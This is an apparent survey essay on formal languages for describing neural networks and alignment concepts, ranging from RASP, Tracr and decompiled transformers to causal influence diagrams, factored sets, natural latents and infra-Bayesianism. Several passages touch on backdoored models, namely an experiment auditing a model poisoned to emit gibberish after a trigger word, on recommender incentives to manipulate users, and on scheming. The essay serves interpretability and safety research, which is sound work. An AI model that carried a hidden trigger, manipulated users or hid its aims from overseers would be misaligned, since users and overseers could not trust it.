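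Defenders of category theory usually say it makes partial explanations easier to combine and compare. It does so only if the explanations define their shared inputs and outputs the same way. Suppose one team diagrams the attention head that records the previous token, and another diagrams the induction head that reads that record. The diagrams fit together if both teams use "previous token" to mean the same directions in the activations. If they don't, the mismatch will be obvious in the diagrams, whereas explanations in English could seem to agree. But the teams can't use category theory to find the right directions.

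The new results so far concern explanations in general rather than the contents of a particular network. In a stronger demonstration, researchers would take two teams' explanations of neighbouring parts of one language model, join them, calculate a limit on the combined error, and then test the joined explanation on the model.

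## Would programs or new words describe networks better?

Category theory can show whether explanations fit together, but someone still has to write the explanations. Programs are an obvious way to write them, because they have exact rules, anyone can run them, and a short one can cover inputs of any length. Some researchers instead keep ordinary language but restrict its grammar or add words for concepts that have no name.

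### A programming language for transformers

RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a row of values, one for each position in the text. Two rows are built in: "tokens" holds the text and "indices" numbers the positions from 0. The main operations are:

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
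|---|---|---|
| arithmetic and logic | computes a new value at each position separately | ordinary units |
| select | compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition | attention scores |
| aggregate | averages, for each position, the values at the positions it selected | attention output |

The induction head takes three lines:

```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
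match = select(prev, tokens, ==)
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

In each "select", the first row belongs to the position that a head reads from and the second to the position that it updates. The first line is the earlier head, which records previous tokens, and the other two lines are the induction head itself:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | quick | brown | fox | quick | brown |
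| prev | none | quick | brown | fox | quick |
| Index selected by "match" | none | none | none | 1 | 2 |
| next | none | none | none | brown | fox |

Weiss and colleagues had in mind transformers that see a whole text at once. Language models can't look ahead, so *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a version in which each position can select only itself and earlier positions. The table follows this rule. Without the rule, the program would already give "brown" for the first "quick", because it could read the answer from the next position.

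A reader can derive from these three lines that the model continues A B … A with B, so RASP passes the second of the five tests for a notation. The program also shows how large the network has to be. The second "select" uses the result of the first "aggregate", so the two heads must be in different layers. RASP's compiler works out the size automatically. For a program that checks two kinds of brackets, it computed two layers and three heads, the same as in a transformer that other researchers had designed by hand.

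However, RASP simplifies attention. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary, "match" selects both names and "aggregate" gives them equal weight, while a real attention head might give one 90% of its attention. Weiss and colleagues also don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one by hand in any programming language.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

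```
is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
frac = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and frac is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here, frac depends on is_x, which depends on the tokens.
2. It lists every value that each variable could take.
3. It converts each operation into a block of the network, either a set of ordinary units or an attention head.
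4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the activations, so that no two variables overlap.
6. It computes the weight matrices.

The result has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold is_x and frac.

Researchers can use compiled models to test interpretability methods, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip whose design they knew. If a method's explanation doesn't match the program, the method is wrong. But compiled models are easier to analyse than trained ones, mainly because step 5 rules out superposition. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by training compiled models to fit into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition.

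### From weights back to program

Recovering a program from a network that nobody designed is harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts by translating the whole transformer into its own version of RASP, which uses real attention shares instead of yes-or-no selection. The translation is exact if the steps that keep activations at a standard size can be replaced by linear ones, but the resulting program is far too long to read. One model with four layers of four heads became 16,201,616 lines.

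They then remove every line that makes little difference to the model's predictions. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations such as "key equals query". The 16-million-line program, which finds the most frequent character in a string, shrank to three lines. The program for a one-layer model for the same task went from 56 lines to three.

The researchers count a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position that matters for the task. They trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150:

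| Tasks | Model works on longer inputs | Decompiled | Model fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the recovered programs copies a string in which no token occurs twice. Apart from special handling of the start and end of the string, it is the three-line induction head above. The researchers had put "key equals query" and "key equals query minus one" in the library of standard operations, which helped, but the method found the combination by itself. A circuit diagram for this task would need arrows from every position to the output, because the matching token could be anywhere. The program expresses these arrows in one line and works for strings of any length.

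The table also gives evidence on whether networks have short descriptions at all. Although the models were of similar size, the method found a short program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model had learned a general rule, and for none of the six on which models broke down on longer inputs. But some failures may be due to the method. For one bracket language, it failed when replacing the steps that standardise activations.

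These models have at most four layers and 256 activations per position. For each task, Huang and colleagues kept the model that performed best on long inputs. They have not tried the method on a language model. They doubt that a whole language model could be a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

Another option is to build networks that are easy to turn into code. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Discrete Transformer" in which each attention head learns to copy a single number from a single position, and each small block of units usually reads only two numbers. A program then looks for a formula that fits each block. The extracted code was right every time on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Its accuracy on the other four was 99%, 98%, 67% and, for a physics task called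 "magnetic", 2%. The researchers had excluded tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express.

One task was "exclusive or" for the current input x and the previous input p. With duplicate terms combined, the extracted code is:

```
v = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
y = -0.56*v + 0.17*x + 0.17*p
```

Multiplying this out and rounding gives y = x + p - 2xp, which is correct for all four pairs of inputs. The raw code is exact enough to run, but hardly anyone would recognise "exclusive or" in it, so a program needs tidying before people can understand it. The tidy formula gives 0.5 for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the small "exclusive or" network from earlier gives 1, so two networks can do the same task and still need different programs.

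### Programs for a language model's attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied the idea to existing language models by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the code. They showed it where each attention head attends in some sample texts and asked for a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. It wrote 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

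They score a program by how much its predicted attention shares overlap with the real ones. They add up the smaller of the real and predicted shares at each position, then divide by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

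These averages use the best program for each head from the whole collection. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, that program was written for a different head. Some programs describe a common pattern well, but the method seldom found a head's best description by studying that head. Many GPT-2 heads also attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to predict and may not matter much.

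The researchers therefore replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. Replacing heads generally did less damage than deleting them. In TinyLlama, however, deleting heads did the same damage as replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so replacing those heads successfully is little evidence that the programs explain them.

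The programs predict where a head attends but not what it copies, which the model's own weights still determine. An attribution graph shows what a head copies but doesn't explain where it attends. The programs also take only the text as input, so a program for an induction head could use the rule "attend to the token after the last occurrence of this one" without representing the earlier head that makes this possible.

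### Labels with a grammar

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have to label millions of features, and usually ask a language model to write the labels in English. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a small formal language, modelled on the search patterns that programmers call regular expressions:

```
[:symbol color:]                          exactly "color"
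[:lexeme color:]                          "color", "colors", "coloring"
[:field color:]                           "red", "blue"
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]             a time followed by "p.m."
@{:context politics:}([:field color:])    "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple"
```

Labels can also contain alternatives and optional parts. The researchers developed the language by going through thousands of features and adding a new element whenever a recurring pattern needed one.

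They compared it with two common ways of producing English labels, on features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. One shows the labelling model five example texts with exact activation values, and the other shows it 20 texts with the active words marked. The formal labels were about as accurate as the English ones at picking out texts that activate a feature. They were also shorter and more consistent:

| | Semantic regex | English, 5 examples | English, 20 examples |
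|---|---|---|---|
| Same label from different samples of texts | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |

Consistent labels make it easier to spot features that do the same thing. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma that both responded to the word "Advertisement" had identical formal labels, although their English labels differed. The grammar also makes it possible to measure a label by counting its parts. Labels for later layers had more parts and used broader categories, which suggests that features become more complex deeper in the model.

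Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on 24 AI experts. Each participant read a label, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar one that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, participants who saw the formal label did at least as well as those who saw the English one. One feature responded to "expected to", but its English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate the feature, but the one they wrote activated it strongly. Formal labels can be too brief. When the label was only "days of the week", many people wrote "Monday", but the feature responded much more to days within full sentences.

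This is better evidence than exists for attribution graphs on the fifth test, whether people other than the inventors benefit. But the participants came from the researchers' own institution, and the 12 features already had accurate labels of both kinds. The study was also too small to measure how large the benefit was.

The language does less well on the first test, that each expression has one meaning, because the words inside the brackets are still English. The label [:field musician:] describes a feature that responds to names like "Taylor Swift", but a reader would expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" too. Labels for features that respond to many unrelated things become long, incoherent lists.

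### New words for machine concepts

A grammar doesn't help if the right word is missing, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that it often is. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some of a model's concepts have no English name and some human concepts have no exact counterpart in the model. The paper therefore treats interpretability as a communication problem and proposes inventing words (neologisms), as people do when they need to discuss something new. A useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

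Researchers taught a language model one new word for controlling the length of its answers and another for getting more varied answers. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), new words worked better than examples in the prompt for combining several properties, such as making an answer short and including numbers in it.

These experiments show that people can teach a model a word for something they already understand. To understand AI, people would mostly need words for things that only the model understands. The follow-up takes a step in this direction by asking models what the new words mean. A model that had learned a word for wrong answers explained in plain English that such answers are incorrect. But the researchers had chosen that concept themselves, so they knew what a good explanation would look like.

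A new word also conveys less than a notation, because a person can't work out its meaning from its form. For the model, that meaning is a list of numbers found by training. A person needs a definition or examples to understand the word, whereas chemists could work out from the formula C₂H₆O how many carbon atoms a molecule has.

### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Examples may be enough on their own. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its internals that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They used chess positions that illustrated each concept to teach four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving such positions.

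The four grandmasters learned without a name or formula for what they were learning. At least for lifelong experts in the subject, this supports the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network. But four players are too few to show how often such teaching works.

Chess players can also get better at positions without being able to state the concept they are using, but a safety researcher usually has to tell other people what a model is doing and convince them. Understanding is also easier to check in chess, because AlphaZero can supply the best move in any position. Researchers have no similar way to check whether they have correctly understood a concept related to deception.

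### Descriptions written by AI models

All these languages are meant for human readers. If an AI model can read activations or weights and describe them in English, people may not need a notation at all.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the same year. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a short English text, and the second estimates the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for making the estimate close to the original activations, so nobody has to supply a correct description. The error in the estimate also gives a score for each text.

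But a good score doesn't mean that the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it describes what they do. A catalogue number similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training doesn't require a text to rule out competing accounts of the same activations.

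Training can make this problem worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the texts became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. They trace this partly to the score. Suppose one description fits activations that are 1 or -1 equally often, and another fits activations that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the two descriptions get the same score. Their method, which scores the whole range of activations that fit a text, kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

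*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces other systems, which answer questions about activations instead of writing a fixed description. They are hard to evaluate for a different reason. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as a child, the oracle might recover the words "my homework" and guess from them. The answer could be right even if the model did not represent the user's age at all.

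### AI models as interpretability researchers

AI agents can also run the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent system repeated six published circuit analyses and seemed to do about as well as the experts, but agreement with published explanations proved to be a poor measure of performance. Several explanations of one circuit can be valid, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that a model may remember the published one. That paper also finds that software increasingly locates circuits automatically, while people still do most of the explaining.

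Agents may be more useful for checking research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had agents review interpretability research by examining its code and data as well as the paper. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's 17,253 weights and tell which game the network played, without using any tools. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heat map from which a person could guess most of the games. In Breakout, for example, the paddle shows up as a line along the bottom.

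Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and tested its limits. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game every time. On networks trained for new games, Astra reliably found where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them. The player had to stand still to hit them.

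The results were similar when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to audit language models from their weights alone. They gave Astra two small models, one of which had been trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified that model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the trigger, and in the second case it mostly concluded that the model had been trained to stop early.

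The models did much better on networks that other models had written as programs. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, in which it made only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero. Opus 5.5 and a separate run of Astra each translated this network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. It is not yet clear whether this would work on trained networks, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero.

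### Does checking still need a formal language?

The Breakout experiment shows why code is useful even when AI models do the reading. The researchers could run each program alongside the network and count the disagreements, without trusting the model that wrote it. Nobody can run an English description, so another model has to interpret it. If both models misread a word in the same way, the error may go unnoticed.

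English claims that make specific predictions are an exception. Anyone can test the claim that a model writes gibberish after a certain word by typing that word. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, check descriptions similarly, with tasks such as determining whether a hint misled a model or whether the model made something up without saying so. All their scores improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made them worse, so they measure something that the rebuilding score misses. Agents can also investigate a model by testing only its behaviour, and Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have so far given such agents no clear advantage.

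Claims about internal steps, such as "the model remembers the previous word", need more precision. Testing one by intervention requires an exact account of the steps, such as a program, and an alignment map. An AI model could write both, and a person could then run the test without reading either. But without understanding the program, they would struggle to judge whether the test covers the situations that matter, such as an unusual prompt that makes the model behave dangerously.

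## Does alignment theory lack an adequate language?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Interpretability researchers can check a description against a network's weights, but alignment theorists also need to describe systems that nobody has built. They have to reason about agents, which choose actions to pursue goals, and about what incentives those agents would have. They also need concepts that would still make sense to a system whose model of the world is very different from ours. They have mostly used English for this, and they disagree about what many of their words mean.

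### Disputed words

Machine-learning researchers traditionally give an agent a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and training the agent to score highly. The 2026 blog post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* argues that this way of thinking had no place for telling an AI system what to do in plain English. (An ontology is the set of basic concepts people use to divide up a subject.) A chatbot's "goal" could now mean the reward function that shaped it, the instruction a user just typed, or whatever the chatbot is actually trying to bring about.

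The term "goal misgeneralization" has a related problem. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always next to a green door. In a new maze, where the two are far apart, it goes to the door. The goals "reach the exit" and "reach the green door" fit the training mazes equally well, yet researchers might say the agent learned the wrong one. The post argues that "correct generalization" is not a well-defined concept.

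"Optimizer" is just as hard to define. A chess program that searches through possible moves for the best one seems to be an optimizer. A huge table listing the move that program would choose in each position would play identically without searching, so behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether a system is an optimizer.

According to the post, alignment researchers wasted effort translating their ideas into the terms of machine learning, and should instead develop their own concepts until these can replace the old ones. Its best example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its situation, which made little sense in the older vocabulary but turned out to describe language models well. The post grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. It also criticises newer alignment terms, including "scheming", which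 usually means a model hiding its real aims from the people overseeing it.

In the comments, one reader objected that researchers do not treat scheming as a yes-or-no property, and that they can use the concept before anyone has settled what "alignment" means. The history of the word "feature" supports this objection, since interpretability researchers have learned a good deal without agreeing on a definition of it. Another reader called research on the "personas" of language models, which the post praises, unfalsifiable.

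### A language for rough drafts

Exact definitions usually come late, once a researcher knows roughly what to define. One proposal for the earlier stage is to write ideas down as S-expressions, the nested lists in brackets used in the programming language Lisp. A first draft of a theory of intelligence might look like this:

```
(intelligence
  (world-model)
  (efficient-planning)
  (updateable-world-model))
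```

The brackets show what belongs to what, even when the words are vague. A reader can still see that the draft's list wrongly mixes the parts of intelligence with properties of those parts, since the third item is just the first with an added property. A short program could also find every name that still lacks a definition.

This draft is deliberately faulty, though, and an ordinary bulleted list would show the same fault. S-expressions have rules for arranging symbols but none for what the symbols mean, so nobody can calculate with them or show that a draft is false. Supporters see this as an advantage while there is no theory yet.

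Other alignment researchers have gone straight to exact formalisms for particular questions:

| Question | Formalism |
|---|---|
| Would a system gain by influencing something? | Causal influence diagrams |
| Which variables are basic, and which came first? | Finite factored sets |
| Would a different mind need the same concept? | Natural latents |
| How should an agent act if none of its hypotheses is exactly true? | Infra-Bayesianism |

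### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally affects the second. An arrow into a decision node also means that the agent knows the value of the first node when it chooses.

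Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, consider a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Here, round brackets mark structure nodes, square brackets the decision and angle brackets the utility:

```
(original opinions) --> (model of opinions) --> [posts to show] ----> <clicks>
         |                                             |                  ^
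         |                                             v                  |
         +-------------------------------------> (new opinions) ----------+
```

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to a utility node. Such a path runs from the posts through the user's new opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. No path runs from the posts to the user's original opinions, so the system has no incentive to control those.

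Behind the rule is a definition that compares two situations, one of them imaginary. Suppose that heated posts make users angry, and that users click as follows:

| Posts | User | Clicks per 10 posts |
|---|---|---|
| calm | calm | 5 |
| heated | angry | 8 |
| heated | calm | 4 |

The best policy is to show heated posts, which get 8 clicks. The third row, where the user sees heated posts but stays calm, never happens because heated posts make users angry. It isolates the effect of the anger, since the system would get only 4 clicks without it. Changing the user's opinions therefore helps the system reach its goal, which is what Everitt and colleagues mean by an instrumental control incentive.

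They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the new opinions. With the numbers above, the predicted reward would be 5 clicks for calm posts and 4 for heated ones, so the system would show calm posts. This works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model trained on the clicks of angry users would bring the problem back.

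*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted an incentive whenever the agent would benefit from being able to set a variable. By that definition, the recommender has an incentive to change the user's original opinions, even though it cannot. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identified this mistake and introduced a definition that excludes such cases. In English, both definitions could be paraphrased as "the agent wants to influence this".

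Everitt and colleagues proved that some choice of numbers creates the incentive if and only if there is a path. They proved similar rules for three other questions, including which facts an optimal decision responds to. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. If race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, then the most accurate predictions will depend on race even though race is not an input. They will not depend on gender if gender has no connection with grades. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

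A path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The proofs cover a single decision, and someone has to know the causal relationships in advance. The diagram also takes the utility node as given, so it can't answer the question in the maze example. It can show what would benefit a system that maximised clicks, but not whether a network trained on clicks really pursues them.

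People outside the original team had used the diagrams by 2021. Everitt and colleagues mention Holtman's work on value learning and work by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter on AI systems designed to be unambitious. Fox and colleagues wrote open-source software for the diagrams.

### Finite factored sets

Causal diagrams also require someone to choose the variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) wanted to start with only a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. Episode 9 of the AXRP podcast (2021) discusses why this might help with modeling agents. In chess, my guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move. Garrabrant hoped to model such dependencies without treating "belief" or "agency" as basic concepts.

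In this formalism, a variable is a way of sorting the worlds into groups. A factorization is a collection of variables, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each variable always leaves exactly one world. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. The set {0, 1, 2, 3}, for example, has a factorization with two variables:

| | {0, 2} | {1, 3} |
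|---|---|---|
| **{0, 1}** | 0 | 1 |
| **{2, 3}** | 2 | 3 |

One variable picks a row and the other picks a column. Two more factorizations combine the grouping {0, 3} and {1, 2} with either the rows or the columns. The fourth and last has a single variable that puts each number in its own group. A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations.

The variables in the chosen factorization are called factors. The history of any other variable is the smallest set of factors needed to work it out. Variable X comes before variable Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one more factor. Garrabrant's main theorem connects histories with data. The histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are independent in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

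This sometimes allows people to infer the order of events from frequencies alone. Suppose that pairs of bits occur with these frequencies:

| First bit | Second bit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

The bits differ 10% of the time, whether the first bit is 0 or 1. So the first bit is independent of whether the bits match. The second bit is not, because the bits differ in 21% of the pairs that end in 1 and only 5% of those that end in 0. From the first of these facts, Garrabrant's argument derives that the first bit came before the second:

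1. Anyone who knows the second bit and whether the bits match can work out the first bit. So each factor in the first bit's history is also in the history of the second bit or of "match".
2. The first bit and "match" are independent, so they share no factors. The first bit's whole history is therefore part of the second bit's.
3. By the same reasoning, the history of "match" is part of the second bit's history. It contains at least one factor, because the bits don't always match, and this factor is not in the first bit's history.

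A noisy telegraph line would produce such data if the first bit were the one sent and the second the one received. A causal graph with only the two bits could not show which bit was sent, because an arrow in either direction would fit the frequencies.

The inference can go wrong if an independence is a coincidence. If the first bit were 0 exactly half the time and the error rate were still 10%, "match" would be independent of both bits, and the argument would put each bit before the other. People who infer causal graphs from data have to make a similar assumption, that independence reflects structure.

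Garrabrant also uses the order to rank concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Someone could instead call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. By the argument above, colour and number come before bleen and grue, so they are more basic in an exact sense. Olah's "car and cat detector" raised the same kind of question about features.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues reworked the theory in *Factored Space Models* (2024). They emphasise variables that are exact functions of others, such as the temperature of a gas, which depends on the energy of its particles. In general, no causal graph can correctly show all the independences among such variables. Causal abstraction deals with this by using two models, one for each level of description, and a translation between them, whereas a factored space model can contain both levels. The researchers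 say they are interested in applying this to neural networks but do not do so.

Most of the other work seems to come from people close to the project. LessWrong's index *Finite Factored Sets* lists an illustrated introduction by Magdalena Wache, who later worked on the 2024 paper, and toy examples by Thomas Kehrenberg. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) also draws on Garrabrant's work. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always decide if a set of independences implies a given order.

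### Natural latents

A person and an AI system might make the same predictions using different internal concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one can be certain that the other's model also contains a given concept, perhaps under another name. A latent is a variable that someone doesn't observe directly but uses to explain observations.

Suppose that a machine is on or off, and two sensors in different places each record this, together with a random digit of their own. A natural latent has to meet two conditions. Mediation means that the two sensors' records are independent once we know the latent. Redundancy means that either record alone is enough to work out the latent. Only one of these three candidates meets both:

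| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the machine is on | yes | yes |
| Whether it is on, plus the first sensor's digit | yes | no, the second sensor doesn't record that digit |
| A constant that carries no information | no, the records still agree about the machine | yes |

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from Bob's, provided that Bob makes the same predictions and his latent satisfies mediation. This is because each record contains Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must capture everything the two records share.

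They also proved that, among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either sensor's whole record as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. It must therefore be possible to work out Alice's latent from each record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases are usually approximate. Separate regions of a gas give nearly the same estimate of its temperature, and their details are nearly independent given that temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and a very different mind would probably need something equivalent to explain how the regions are related.

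To handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell calculate with Bayes nets, drawings in which arrows show what each variable's probability depends on. They treat a drawing as a claim about a given distribution, which can be true to within a certain number of bits. They use four rules:

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Frankenstein rule | Take each variable's incoming arrows from any of several true drawings, if one ordering of the variables fits them all. The error is at most the sum of their errors. |
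| Factorization transfer | If a drawing is exactly true of a nearby distribution, use it for the real one. The error is at most the distance between the two. |
| Bookkeeping rule | Replace a drawing with one that makes a weaker claim. The error does not grow. |
| Dangly bit lemma | If X nearly determines Y, attach a copy of Y to X in any drawing. The errors add up. |

Here is the Frankenstein rule at work:

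```
A ---> B ---> C      given B, A tells us nothing more about C
A ---> C <--- B      A and B are independent

A      B ---> C      so A tells us nothing about B or C
```

The last drawing takes C's arrow from the first drawing and B's lack of incoming arrows from the second. If the first two drawings are each true to within 0.01 bits, the last is true to within 0.02 bits. The drawings are an operative notation in the full sense, because people can derive new statements by redrawing them and track the error as they go.

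The rules lead to concrete limits. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two results nearly always agree. If every bias is equally likely at the start, someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

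The guarantee applies only where both sides make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts. It also ensures only that a translation exists, so people would still have to find out which of an AI system's variables corresponds to which word. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes to resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction first, then use the results for interpretability. The 2025 paper includes no test on a trained network and cites no applications by others.

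### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. The standard guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. That is unlikely for an AI system in the real world, because the world contains the system itself and other things at least as complex. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism to avoid this assumption.

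An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one. It judges a plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, perhaps because an opponent is choosing them.

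A single distribution cannot represent knowing only that a value lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that has to use one must add an assumption about where the value lies, and some assumptions favour the first machine. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second machine because that machine guarantees at least 0.4. The agent keeps choosing it even if the first machine pays better for a while, since an opponent might be setting a trap.

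The agent also needs a way to learn without abandoning its own plans. Suppose there are two possible worlds and someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent gets 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. On heads, it can choose *a*, which pays 0.2 in the first world and 0.6 in the second, or *b*, which pays 0.5 in both:

| Choice on heads | Worst average before the toss | Worst payoff after heads |
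|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to choose *a* on heads. If it ignored tails after seeing heads, it would switch to *b*. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism gives each distribution a weight and a constant, which records what the agent would have received in the cases it has ruled out. Here the constants are 0.5 for the first world and 0 for the second, so the agent still prefers *a*. Counting the payoffs from tails keeps the agent consistent with its earlier preference, though one can reasonably doubt that they should matter once the coin has landed heads.

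Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In their main experiment, one of two slot machines pays out more often, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally costs the player 1,000. Regret is how much less an agent earns than the best policy would:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
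| 99% | ordinary, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | ordinary, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | ordinary, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than an ordinary agent whose expectations were badly wrong, but no better than one whose expectations were correct. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its regret about a hundred times higher.

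The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a second box alone. With the payoffs in this version, leaving the second box alone is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent's choice changed at that threshold. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested how it compares policies rather than how it handles unknown probabilities.

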